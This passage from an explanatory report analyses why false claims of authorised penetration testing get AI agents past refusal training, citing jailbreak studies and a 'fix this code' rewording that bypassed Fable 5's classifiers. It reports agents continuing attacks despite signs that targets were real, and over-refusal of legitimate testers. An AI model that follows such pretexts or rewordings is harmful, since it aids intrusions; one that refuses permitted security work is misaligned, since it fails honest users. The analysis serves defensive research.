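In Cisco Talos's collection, a stated scope let the model check each target. The tests by Jones and colleagues suggest that a scope also makes the model more willing to start, which is a risk because the scope may be invented.

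GPT-5.2 was the main exception, refusing 62% of the time despite the scope. Jones and colleagues found that it had looked at the website before refusing in only 13 cases, so it usually decided from the request alone. Such refusals may stop an attacker, but they would also stop the organisation's own testers.

Jones and colleagues argue that agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, because a mistake there could do so much damage. By that standard, the near-zero refusal rates are failures. But hospitals and power companies also hire penetration testers, and refusing those testers' legitimate requests would be a false refusal.

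### How earlier messages change the answer

An agent session differs from a single question partly because the model has already read and written a lot by the time it makes a decision. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of earlier messages by putting 150 real questions from a security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models had no tools, so the study tested only the advice they gave.

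One experiment used the 50 questions whose purpose or authorisation was unclear. Asked directly, the models gave full help 75.3% of the time. That rate fell to 57.8% when the conversation began with two invented refusals of the same question, and rose to 81.0% when it began with two invented acceptances. The rise did not appear in a repeat with fewer questions.

A model that has refused once may therefore be more likely to refuse again in the same conversation. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new session.

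In another experiment, Yang and colleagues led models through a task in steps, from an explanation to a small demonstration, and then asked for another version. Opus 4.6 gave full help with 72 of 75 questions when asked directly, but with 37 after the stepwise conversation. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67 to 20. These models could see every previous step, whereas each sub-agent in the GTG-1002 campaign saw only one piece of the work, so the results don't necessarily conflict with that campaign's use of task decomposition.

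However, the models also became more cautious with clearly benign questions in these conversations, giving full help on 180 of 200, down from 199. They may have been reacting partly to the odd, scripted form of the conversation rather than to any harmful purpose.

GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, gave more full answers after the stepwise conversation, 59 compared with 44 when asked directly. OpenAI's systems blocked 19 of the 75 direct questions before the model could answer, but blocked none when the same questions came at the end of the conversation. The model itself refused slightly more often after the conversation.

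Yang and colleagues tagged candidate questions by whether the writer claimed authorisation, but their published results don't compare the answers by that tag. That comparison would be an easy way to check whether Campbell and colleagues' finding holds for newer models, although the answers compared would still be to different questions.

### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would vary only the claim across the same set of tasks. Each task would appear with no claim, with a bare claim of permission, and with a claim that includes a scope. In some runs, a neutral sentence of similar length should replace the claim, to separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of adding text. The experimenters would also need to run every version several times in new sessions, including those the model answered at first, which would fix the main flaw in the rewording test.

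To find out why the earlier results differ, the experimenters would repeat this for defensive and offensive tasks, and for single questions and agent sessions. They would also put the claim in the user's message in some runs and in the model's standing instructions in others. If claims raised refusals of defensive questions but lowered refusals of offensive agent tasks, both earlier findings could be right. If claims lowered refusals everywhere, the increase in refusals in the students' data probably came from small numbers, faulty labels or older models.

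The agent sessions should use systems that the experimenters own. Some should look like a live company's systems and others like practice targets. Otherwise a model might cooperate because it recognises a training application, as could have happened in Erdem's runs. The experimenters should also count what the agent did, since it can object and then run the command anyway.

This does not require an enormous study. About 210 independent requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 11.6% and 21.8%. Campbell and colleagues had only about 135 requests with a claim. Detecting smaller effects would take many more requests, and repeated runs of the same request would not count as independent.

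### Refusals and false refusals in 2026 models

On single questions, newer models appear to refuse far fewer legitimate requests than the 2024 models did. In the direct version of the stepwise experiment, 199 of the 200 answers to benign questions gave full help. The remaining 0.5% compares with a 12.2% refusal rate in the students' data. Some of this improvement is probably real, but Yang and colleagues didn't use a phrase-matching program to count refusals, and they selected questions that three experts agreed were clearly benign, whereas students under attack in a competition write messier requests.

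The models differed more on the 50 unclear questions. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each helped fully with 47 and partially with the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol helped fully with 30 and partially with ten, and OpenAI's systems blocked the remaining ten. Nobody knows enough about the askers to say whether those blocks were false refusals.

Experts and users may disagree about which requests a model should refuse. In one forum question, a person said they were testing the login limits on their own website. The experts classed the question as high-risk and decided that a model should refuse it, because the technique would help someone get around those limits on any site. If the person was telling the truth, that would be a false refusal by Campbell and colleagues' definition.

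The most recent evidence on coding agents comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests when they release it. Anthropic's cards separate malicious requests from dual-use and benign ones, so readers can see whether a model has become better at telling them apart or just more or less willing to help.

Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused legitimate ones more often. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, that model helped with dual-use and benign security tasks most often of the models compared, and refused malicious ones least often. Both results look more like a change in general willingness to help than an improvement in judgement. Mythos 5.1 showed less of a trade-off. Anthropic reports that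 it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models while still helping with legitimate security work.

These comparisons don't measure how often a false claim of authorisation turns a refusal into help. The testing pretext works by making a malicious request look like a dual-use one. A model that helps with nearly all dual-use tasks could therefore reliably refuse openly malicious requests, which are easy to classify, and still be easy to deceive.

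Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's agent behaviour without the additional safeguards used in the released product, so customers will meet more resistance than these results suggest. It has given those safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing their false positives. Safeguards outside the model can also change quickly. Early testing of Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), although Fable 5.2's classifiers still block penetration testing.

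## Why the pretext works against refusal training

Most explanations of why a false claim of authorised testing gets past refusal training involve faults in what the model has learned, which better training could reduce. A more basic explanation is that an honest tester and a careful liar can send the same text, and a model that sees only the text can't tell them apart. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from models answering single questions, so it is less certain to apply to coding agents.

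### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later papers on jailbreaks still use its terms. One reason, which it calls competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it would go against what the model learned from the rest of its training.

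One attack by Wei and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favours following it. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so once the model has written it, its training on text favours continuing with an answer. In a test of 32 harmful requests on GPT-4, a 2023 model, the attack worked for 22%, compared with 6% when the opening was just a greeting. The difference is only about five requests, but it is in the direction they predicted.

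*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to claims that a request is for research or education. Such claims appeal to the model's training to be helpful, which weakens the safety constraint by comparison. The testing pretext seems to fit this account, since developers train models to help people do their jobs.

However, a system owner's permission can make an otherwise harmful answer acceptable, while an enthusiastic opening cannot. If the claim of authorisation is true, helping is both useful and allowed, so the objectives don't conflict. If the claim is false and the model accepts it, the model may have weighed its objectives correctly but been wrong about the facts.

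The remedy depends on which of these happened. No client's permission could have justified the ransom notes Claude wrote in the GTG-2002 extortion case, so it seems to have given safety too little weight. Scanning a server for someone who claims to have a client looks more like a mistake about the facts. Training a model to weigh safety more heavily in cases like this would stop some attackers, but it would also stop the model from helping honest testers.

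Wei and colleagues argued that building larger models would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objectives. They couldn't inspect how GPT-4 or Claude was trained, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not sufficiently understood.

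### Mismatched generalisation

The other failure Wei and colleagues describe is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from much more varied text than it learns its refusals from, so it can handle some inputs that its safety training never covered. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were in Base64 and asked for an encoded answer, compared with 3% when they were in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, was less vulnerable to this attack because it mostly couldn't read the encoding.

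Attackers write the testing pretext in ordinary professional English, and developers have known about false claims of this kind for years, so their safety training probably includes some. Mismatched generalisation more plausibly explains what happens later in an agent session. A model that has learned to refuse harmful chat messages may not have learned to stop when the output of its two-hundredth command gives it reason to. This would fit the cases where agents found real customer data in a supposed exercise and carried on. But developers publish little about how much of their safety training uses long agent sessions, so for current models this is a guess.

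### Resemblance to harmful text

Campbell and colleagues linked refusals by 2024 models to the overall meaning of a request. They also checked whether refused requests were close together in meaning. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of an answered one.

The students in that study were all honest, so differences in intent can't explain why the models refused some of them and not others. Campbell and colleagues think the models learned to treat requests as suspect when their meaning is close to that of harmful text, though they leave open exactly what sets the boundary. If they are right, a cover story works when it moves a request outside that boundary, whether or not the story is true.

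The introduction to a request can determine whether a model refuses it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models the same request with two different introductions. The request was to copy apparent credential files from a company's cloud storage and then clear the activity logs. The models refused when the introduction was openly malicious and complied when given the other one.

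Linder and colleagues present this as an inconsistency, which is only partly fair. A model should take an admission of bad intent into account, because honest users have no reason to make one. The compliance is more worrying. Claude objected to deleting logs in the Mexican case, but these three models did not, even though security experts judged that legitimate users would seldom make such a request. This is only one pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

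Rewording a request slightly can still change whether newer models answer it safely. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks from seven areas of harm, one of which was breaking into computer systems. For each task they wrote a benign request, a malicious one and an ambiguous one, then reworded the ambiguous one four times without changing its meaning. On average, a model answered all five wordings of the ambiguous request safely for 53% of the tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

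An attacker who gets a safe answer therefore has a fair chance of getting an unsafe one by rephrasing. Some of the variation is probably random, though, because Uppaal and colleagues ran many of the models at settings that make answers to the same prompt vary. Their measure of safety is also rough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and in a check on ambiguous requests its harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

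Resemblance doesn't easily explain the more specific objections in real attack logs, such as Claude's reply that bug bounty researchers don't need to hide their actions. Claude's explanation may not reflect what caused the refusal, but a model that responded only to general resemblance would be unlikely to pick out that contradiction.

### Task decomposition

Linder and colleagues propose rating each request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. They rate a request to scan a private codebase for common flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack. If the user also asks for code to exploit the flaws, they rate the contribution as meaningful, and if the model must then find and attack vulnerable targets, they rate it as full or nearly full automation. An attacker could get around this system by asking for the pieces in separate sessions and combining the results, so that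 no session receives the highest rating. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this problem, cite GTG-1002 as an example, and recommend additional controls that apply across requests.

A model that sees only one step of an attack can miss much of the evidence that the user is malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of users are malicious and that an attack involves ten steps, each of which an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to request. A model that sees one step should estimate about a 1.5% chance that the user is malicious, while a model that sees all ten should estimate about 37%, if the steps are independent pieces of evidence.

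But seeing every step helps the model only if attackers take some steps more often than testers do. A real penetration test also moves from scanning to exploitation to using captured passwords. If every step is equally common in tests and attacks, the estimate stays at 1% however many steps the model sees. The useful evidence is whatever doesn't belong in a test, and decomposition can hide it. The attacker then only needs the pretext to explain steps that a tester might really take.

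Decomposition can't explain the GTG-2002 case or the novice's fourteen breaches, because the attackers made little effort to hide the wider operation from the model.

### Role-play and long agent sessions

Role-play prompts give the model a character to play. The most successful one that Wei and colleagues tested worked on 75% of the harmful requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3, another 2023 model. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude against harmful role-play, which also made it refuse a harmless request in the same role-plays. Claude was still vulnerable to other methods, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded.

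A false role as a security tester is harder to train against than a role as a fictional villain, because honest security companies also give models the tester role.

Once a model has accepted a premise, the premise may also influence what it does next. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied this within single answers from small open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Training in mathematics or code had raised the share of requests in a standard test to which these models gave harmful answers from less than 5% to between 60% and 95%.

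In many of these cases, the excuse came from the model's own reasoning. When a user asked how to steal card details from a shop's customers, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not said so. Yong and Bach measured a model's internal activity after each sentence of its reasoning. After sentences that excused the request, the signal associated with harmfulness weakened and the signal associated with compliance grew. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal after such a sentence, the model began to refuse again. This is fairly direct evidence that an assumption made early in an answer can change how the answer ends.

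When asked to classify the same requests, these models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, so competing objectives explain the failure in this experiment better than missing information does. An attacker who claims to be a tester supplies the kind of excuse that these models generated on their own, though Yong and Bach did not test excuses supplied by users.

The evidence for current models in long agent sessions is more limited. The best comes from Anthropic's replays of its 2026 incidents, in which Mythos 5 often continued despite signs that its target was real, though those sessions began with a mistake by the testers rather than a lie from an attacker. Yang and colleagues' scripted conversations gave mixed results.

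OpenAI has described a related case involving GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put agents into a capture-the-flag exercise and told them which simulated networks they could attack and which systems were off limits. The agents had live internet access, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber classifiers. Two of the 19 events identified in this evaluation involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models, but these counts don't give a rate without the number of runs. The exercise was genuine, so the case is at most indirect evidence about false premises.

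Current agents therefore probably tend to continue within whatever story they start with. It is still unknown how often an attacker's false story makes a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

### A claim that costs a liar nothing

Even a model with none of these faults would have to decide whether to believe the user. Linder and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone. A claim of authorisation adds information only if honest users make it more often than attackers do, and an attacker can type it as easily as anyone else.

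This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly the claim can lose its value. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask for help with an attack are malicious. Helping a malicious person does 20 units of harm, and refusing an honest one does 1. If *p* is the probability that the user is malicious, the expected harm is 20*p* from helping and 1 − *p* from refusing. The model should refuse when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). With no other information, *p* is 10%, so the model should refuse everyone.

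Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users are honest and 100 are malicious, and that 90% of the honest users and 30% of the malicious ones claim to be authorised. Then 810 honest users and 30 malicious ones make the claim. The probability that a user who makes it is malicious is 30/840, or 3.6%, so the model should help.

Attackers then learn that the claim works, and 90% of them start to make it. Suppose that only 60% of honest users make it, perhaps because many don't think to mention it. The claim now comes from 540 honest people and 90 malicious ones. The probability that someone making the claim is malicious is 90/630, or 14.3%, so the model should refuse.

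| Situation (illustrative) | Honest users | Malicious users | Probability of malice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers adapt, with a claim | 810 | 30 | 3.6% | Help |
| Before attackers adapt, without a claim | 90 | 70 | 43.8% | Refuse |
| After attackers adapt, with a claim | 540 | 90 | 14.3% | Refuse |
| After attackers adapt, without a claim | 360 | 10 | 2.7% | Help |

After attackers adapt, the model should refuse people who claim permission and help those who don't. That can't last, because attackers would notice and stop making the claim. If they make it exactly as often as honest users do, the claim carries no information, and the probability goes back to 10% with or without it.

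Even if honest users kept making the claim 90% of the time, instead of falling to 60%, the model should start to refuse once more than 40.5% of attackers made it too. With these costs and this share of malicious users, the claim justifies helping only while attackers make it less than 45% as often as honest users do.

A model that helps only users who make the claim does badly once attackers adapt. Before they adapt, this rule leads to a loss of 690 units per 1,000 users, compared with 900 for refusing everyone. Afterwards the loss rises to 2,160, which is worse than the 2,000 from helping everyone without asking. Attackers can change their story in minutes, whereas a developer has to notice the change and retrain the model or adjust its safeguards.

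In practice, nobody knows the share of malicious users or exactly how much harm a given answer would do. The harm from wrongly helping or wrongly refusing also varies widely between requests. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the model should help unless malice is more likely than not. If wrongly helping is 999 times as bad, the model should refuse when the probability of malice is above 0.1%. Linder and colleagues' framework mostly addresses these differences in harm, by estimating how harmful a request could be, how much it could help defenders and how often legitimate users make it. These estimates can settle many easy cases without any judgement of intent. They help less with penetration testing, where the same exploit may be very useful to a defender and very harmful in an attack.

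Missing information explains why a well-told lie can deceive even a careful model, but not why models carried on after seeing good evidence against the story.

### What better training could fix

A request that contradicts the claim of authorisation gives a model information that the claim alone does not. In the earlier invented example, before attackers adapted, a person who claimed authorisation had a 3.6% chance of being malicious. If 30% of attackers ask the model to delete logs and only 1% of honest testers do, such a request raises that chance to about 53%. A model trained to notice the contradiction should refuse, or at least ask for an explanation, without knowing who the user is.

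This aim seems realistic because models in the real logs already noticed some contradictions, though inconsistently. Developers could train them to keep treating a contradiction as important after the user offers a new story. They could also train agents to ask who authorised each new target, which seemed to help Opus 4.7, although an attacker could prepare a false answer.

A model trained this way can't detect a consistent lie. An attacker who names a plausible client, lists a scope, stays within it and never asks for a ransom note gives the model no reason to refuse. In the example, not asking for log deletion would lower the probability of malice from 3.6% to 2.6%.

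Making attackers keep their stories consistent still helps somewhat, because they would have to delete the logs, estimate what the data is worth and write the threats themselves or with another model. But the agent would help them break in, and the break-in causes much of the harm.

Written guidance has the same limit. Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines that may cover cybersecurity requests, and these often contain context Claude lacks by default. They could describe the stories attackers tend to use, but not whether a particular company has agreed to a particular test. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk.

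### Models that reason about safety policy

Models that reason about safety rules before they answer can still be deceived, which suggests that careless judgement is not the main problem. OpenAI trained its April 2025 model o3 to reason this way, using a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, shows o3 failing on a question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered fully when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

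The published extracts of o3's reasoning suggest why. In them, o3 identified and applied the relevant rule when the wording was suspicious, but when it was neutral, o3 treated the question as a calculation and never mentioned a rule. Reasoning about policy can't help much if the model doesn't recognise that the policy applies, and a good pretext makes the policy seem irrelevant.

Reasoning can also produce excuses for complying, as it did in the models that Yong and Bach studied. They largely fixed this by adding examples of reasoning about safety to the training data. As few as 50 examples gave one of the models refusal rates above 95% on safety tests, with its reasoning ability intact. But those tests used openly harmful requests, for which refusal was always correct, so they don't show that the model could tell a false claim of authorisation from a true one.

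*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) includes examples of a model reasoning that it should not assume the user means well and considering how someone could misuse its answer. Such reasoning would help against the excuses Yong and Bach found. But for a penetration test, the worst case is always that the system's owner never agreed to it, so a model that decided on that basis would refuse honest testers along with attackers.

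Uppaal and colleagues tried to separate failures to recognise a risk from failures to act on it. They showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. They counted the choice of an unrestricted answer as a failure to recognise the risk, and the choice of a limited answer or a refusal as a failure to act on it. Both kinds were common. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so better training might get it to follow its own judgement more reliably. The test used single questions, and a model may judge a request differently when directly asked to assess it.

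OpenAI's more recent method, safe completion, relies less on judging the user. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a score for the answer's helpfulness by a score for its safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 receives 0.5, while a fully safe alternative with a helpfulness score of 0.7 receives 0.7, so the model learns to prefer the alternative. Yuan and colleagues name security research as a common pretext for getting operational detail out of a model, and this reward discourages giving that detail whatever reason the user offers. OpenAI's policy still requires the model to refuse a user who clearly expresses an intention to cause harm.

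In a sample of real ChatGPT requests, GPT-5 Thinking answered the ambiguous ones safely 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many other ways, but Yuan and colleagues also found an improvement on ambiguous requests when they changed only the safety training. However, in Uppaal and colleagues' tests, 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task.

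Safe completion makes lying less useful because an honest tester and an attacker get the same limited answer. This is often acceptable for a chatbot, which can explain a type of flaw without showing how to exploit it. It works much less well for a coding agent, because a tester who asks the agent to break into a client's server needs it to run the attack, and general advice amounts to a refusal. If the developer lets the agent run such attacks, it will also run them for an attacker with a consistent story.

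## Fable 5: blocking penetration testing whatever the user claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safety classifiers that are supposed to block all penetration testing, authorised or not, so a false claim of permission shouldn't help an attacker. Honest testers also lose this help, as do some programmers who only want to fix their own code. On 12 June the US government restricted access to the model, after researchers had got security help from it by asking it to fix code.

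Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers do much to prevent people outside the programme from using that ability.

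### Four categories of request

Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, mostly by what the user wants done.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, log tampering, moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, password attacks, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
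| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, or can do very serious harm. Some have legitimate uses, since a red team may need to evade detection, but Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks. Log tampering is prohibited, so Fable 5's classifiers should block the instruction that Claude called a red flag in the Mexican case, without having to compare it with bug bounty rules.

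Anthropic can't tell from a request for high-risk dual-use work whether the work is authorised, so it blocks the whole category for now. Its programmes for vetted users are meant to provide that information.

Describing an attack as an authorised penetration test persuaded older models to help, but it now names an activity that the classifiers should block. This is consistent with the classifiers for Fable 5 and Opus 5 flagging Anthropic's misconfigured CTF tests at the opening instructions. An attacker now does better to omit the pretext and describe the work as ordinary programming.

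In the earlier invented example, refusing everyone did no worse after attackers changed their claims, because that rule ignored the claims. Attackers can still disguise the task as a different one, such as general IT administration, which is in the benign category. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the activities they leave out.

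Searching for vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic puts it in the low-risk category if other widely available models could find the flaw, and in the high-risk category if not. But a request to check a file doesn't show how well hidden its flaws are, or whether it has any. A classifier therefore can't determine the category from the request alone, and even with the answer it has to estimate whether other models would have found the same flaws.

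### The safety margin and the fallback model

Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. As a result, a request about security has to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than in any previous launch.

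The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful. If a jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests inside the margin, the user gets something that was unlikely to be dangerous anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of them.

When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An honest user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from a fairly strong model, which is better than a flat refusal.

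However, attackers also get access to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, whose safeguards are much easier to defeat. Anthropic ran automated attacks of up to 400 turns in which the attacker could go back to an earlier point after each block. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Trim, the seller who built a commercial hacking platform around the pretext, was already using Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers can therefore limit what an attacker gains by lying to the newer model, but the same lie still works about as well on Opus 4.8 as it did before.

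Anthropic mostly intended this, since it says the classifiers are meant to prevent *uniquely* dangerous behaviour. It also warned that the tasks in the automated test were mostly simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks. In a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts, participants found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks but no universal ones.

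The effect on honest users is harder to measure. Anthropic said at launch that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so a penetration tester could see a fallback in every session without changing it much. The remaining sessions aren't all wrongly blocked security work, since the classifiers also cover subjects such as biology and some blocks are correct. Anthropic conceded in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

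### The export controls

On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who had set a script to send Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

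The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. A Harvard Law Review blog essay pointed out that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

The department relaxed the order on 26 June to let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

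### What the researchers asked Fable 5 to do

The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, which means few people could check her description.

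The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

In this account, the researchers changed how they described the task, but they didn't claim authorisation or say anything about themselves or the code's owner. This still worked much like a successful pretext, because Fable 5 gave them under one description what it had refused under another. A model can't fix a flaw without finding it, so the fixed code reveals much of what a security review would have reported.

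Most of the intrusions in the documented cases would be harder to disguise this way. A user needs the source code to ask for a fix, and someone attacking a company's server often doesn't have it. Trying passwords on a stranger's login page also doesn't resemble debugging. The technique is more useful against open-source software, where an attacker can read the code and use the fix to locate a flaw that other people haven't yet repaired.

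### Anthropic's case and Moussouris's

Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had given the researchers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The company found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

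This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because the researchers tried it on known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find. The same request might have got Fable 5 to find a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but does not describe trying it on harder code.

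The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the work as routine defence. The categories Anthropic published after the dispute class exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, mentions only that the model found and fixed minor flaws. Moussouris's test scripts may explain the difference. To test a fix properly, a script has to trigger the flaw in the old code but not in the new code, so the same script can serve as a simple exploit.

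Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, and said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government treated every company the same way. That seems right if any jailbreak is enough for a recall. The argument is less persuasive if the concern is what the model can do without its safeguards, since the same narrow jailbreak matters more in a more capable model.

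Moussouris made a more basic objection. She argued that Fable 5 had not been bypassed at all, and that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and confirm the fix, so a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She added that attackers could use foreign and openly available models that US export controls don't reach. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop, though Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

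Her argument is strong for this request, since most people who ask a model to fix code want it fixed. But usefulness to defenders isn't a sufficient criterion, because penetration testing is useful to them too. The better criterion is what the user can do with the answer. A repaired file mainly helps someone who maintains the software, whereas a working intrusion gives access to whoever ran it, and the test scripts are somewhere in between.

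### The government's and Amazon's positions

Government officials mostly defended the controls by citing the model's risks, and said little about what the bypass had allowed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, testified to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that the government makes its own assessments, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

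An unnamed official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they had not passed the level of Mythos. This partly explains why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models didn't settle the dispute. Anthropic compared what the models had produced, but the government was worried about what Mythos could produce if its safeguards failed.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave an account harsher on Anthropic. In a post reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it isn't an official account. The Anthropic source,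 by contrast, complained that the government gave no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic says it had received verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak but that the letter did not specify the concern.

The controls may also have had a separate reason. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

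Amazon said very little in public. Its spokesperson neither endorsed nor opposed the controls, stating that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. Politico's unnamed source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Amazon look less like it was trying to damage a company it had invested in. Amazon later joined Anthropic in drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks.

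When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic says that CAISI, a government body, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had started the dispute, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

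### The new classifier and its side effects

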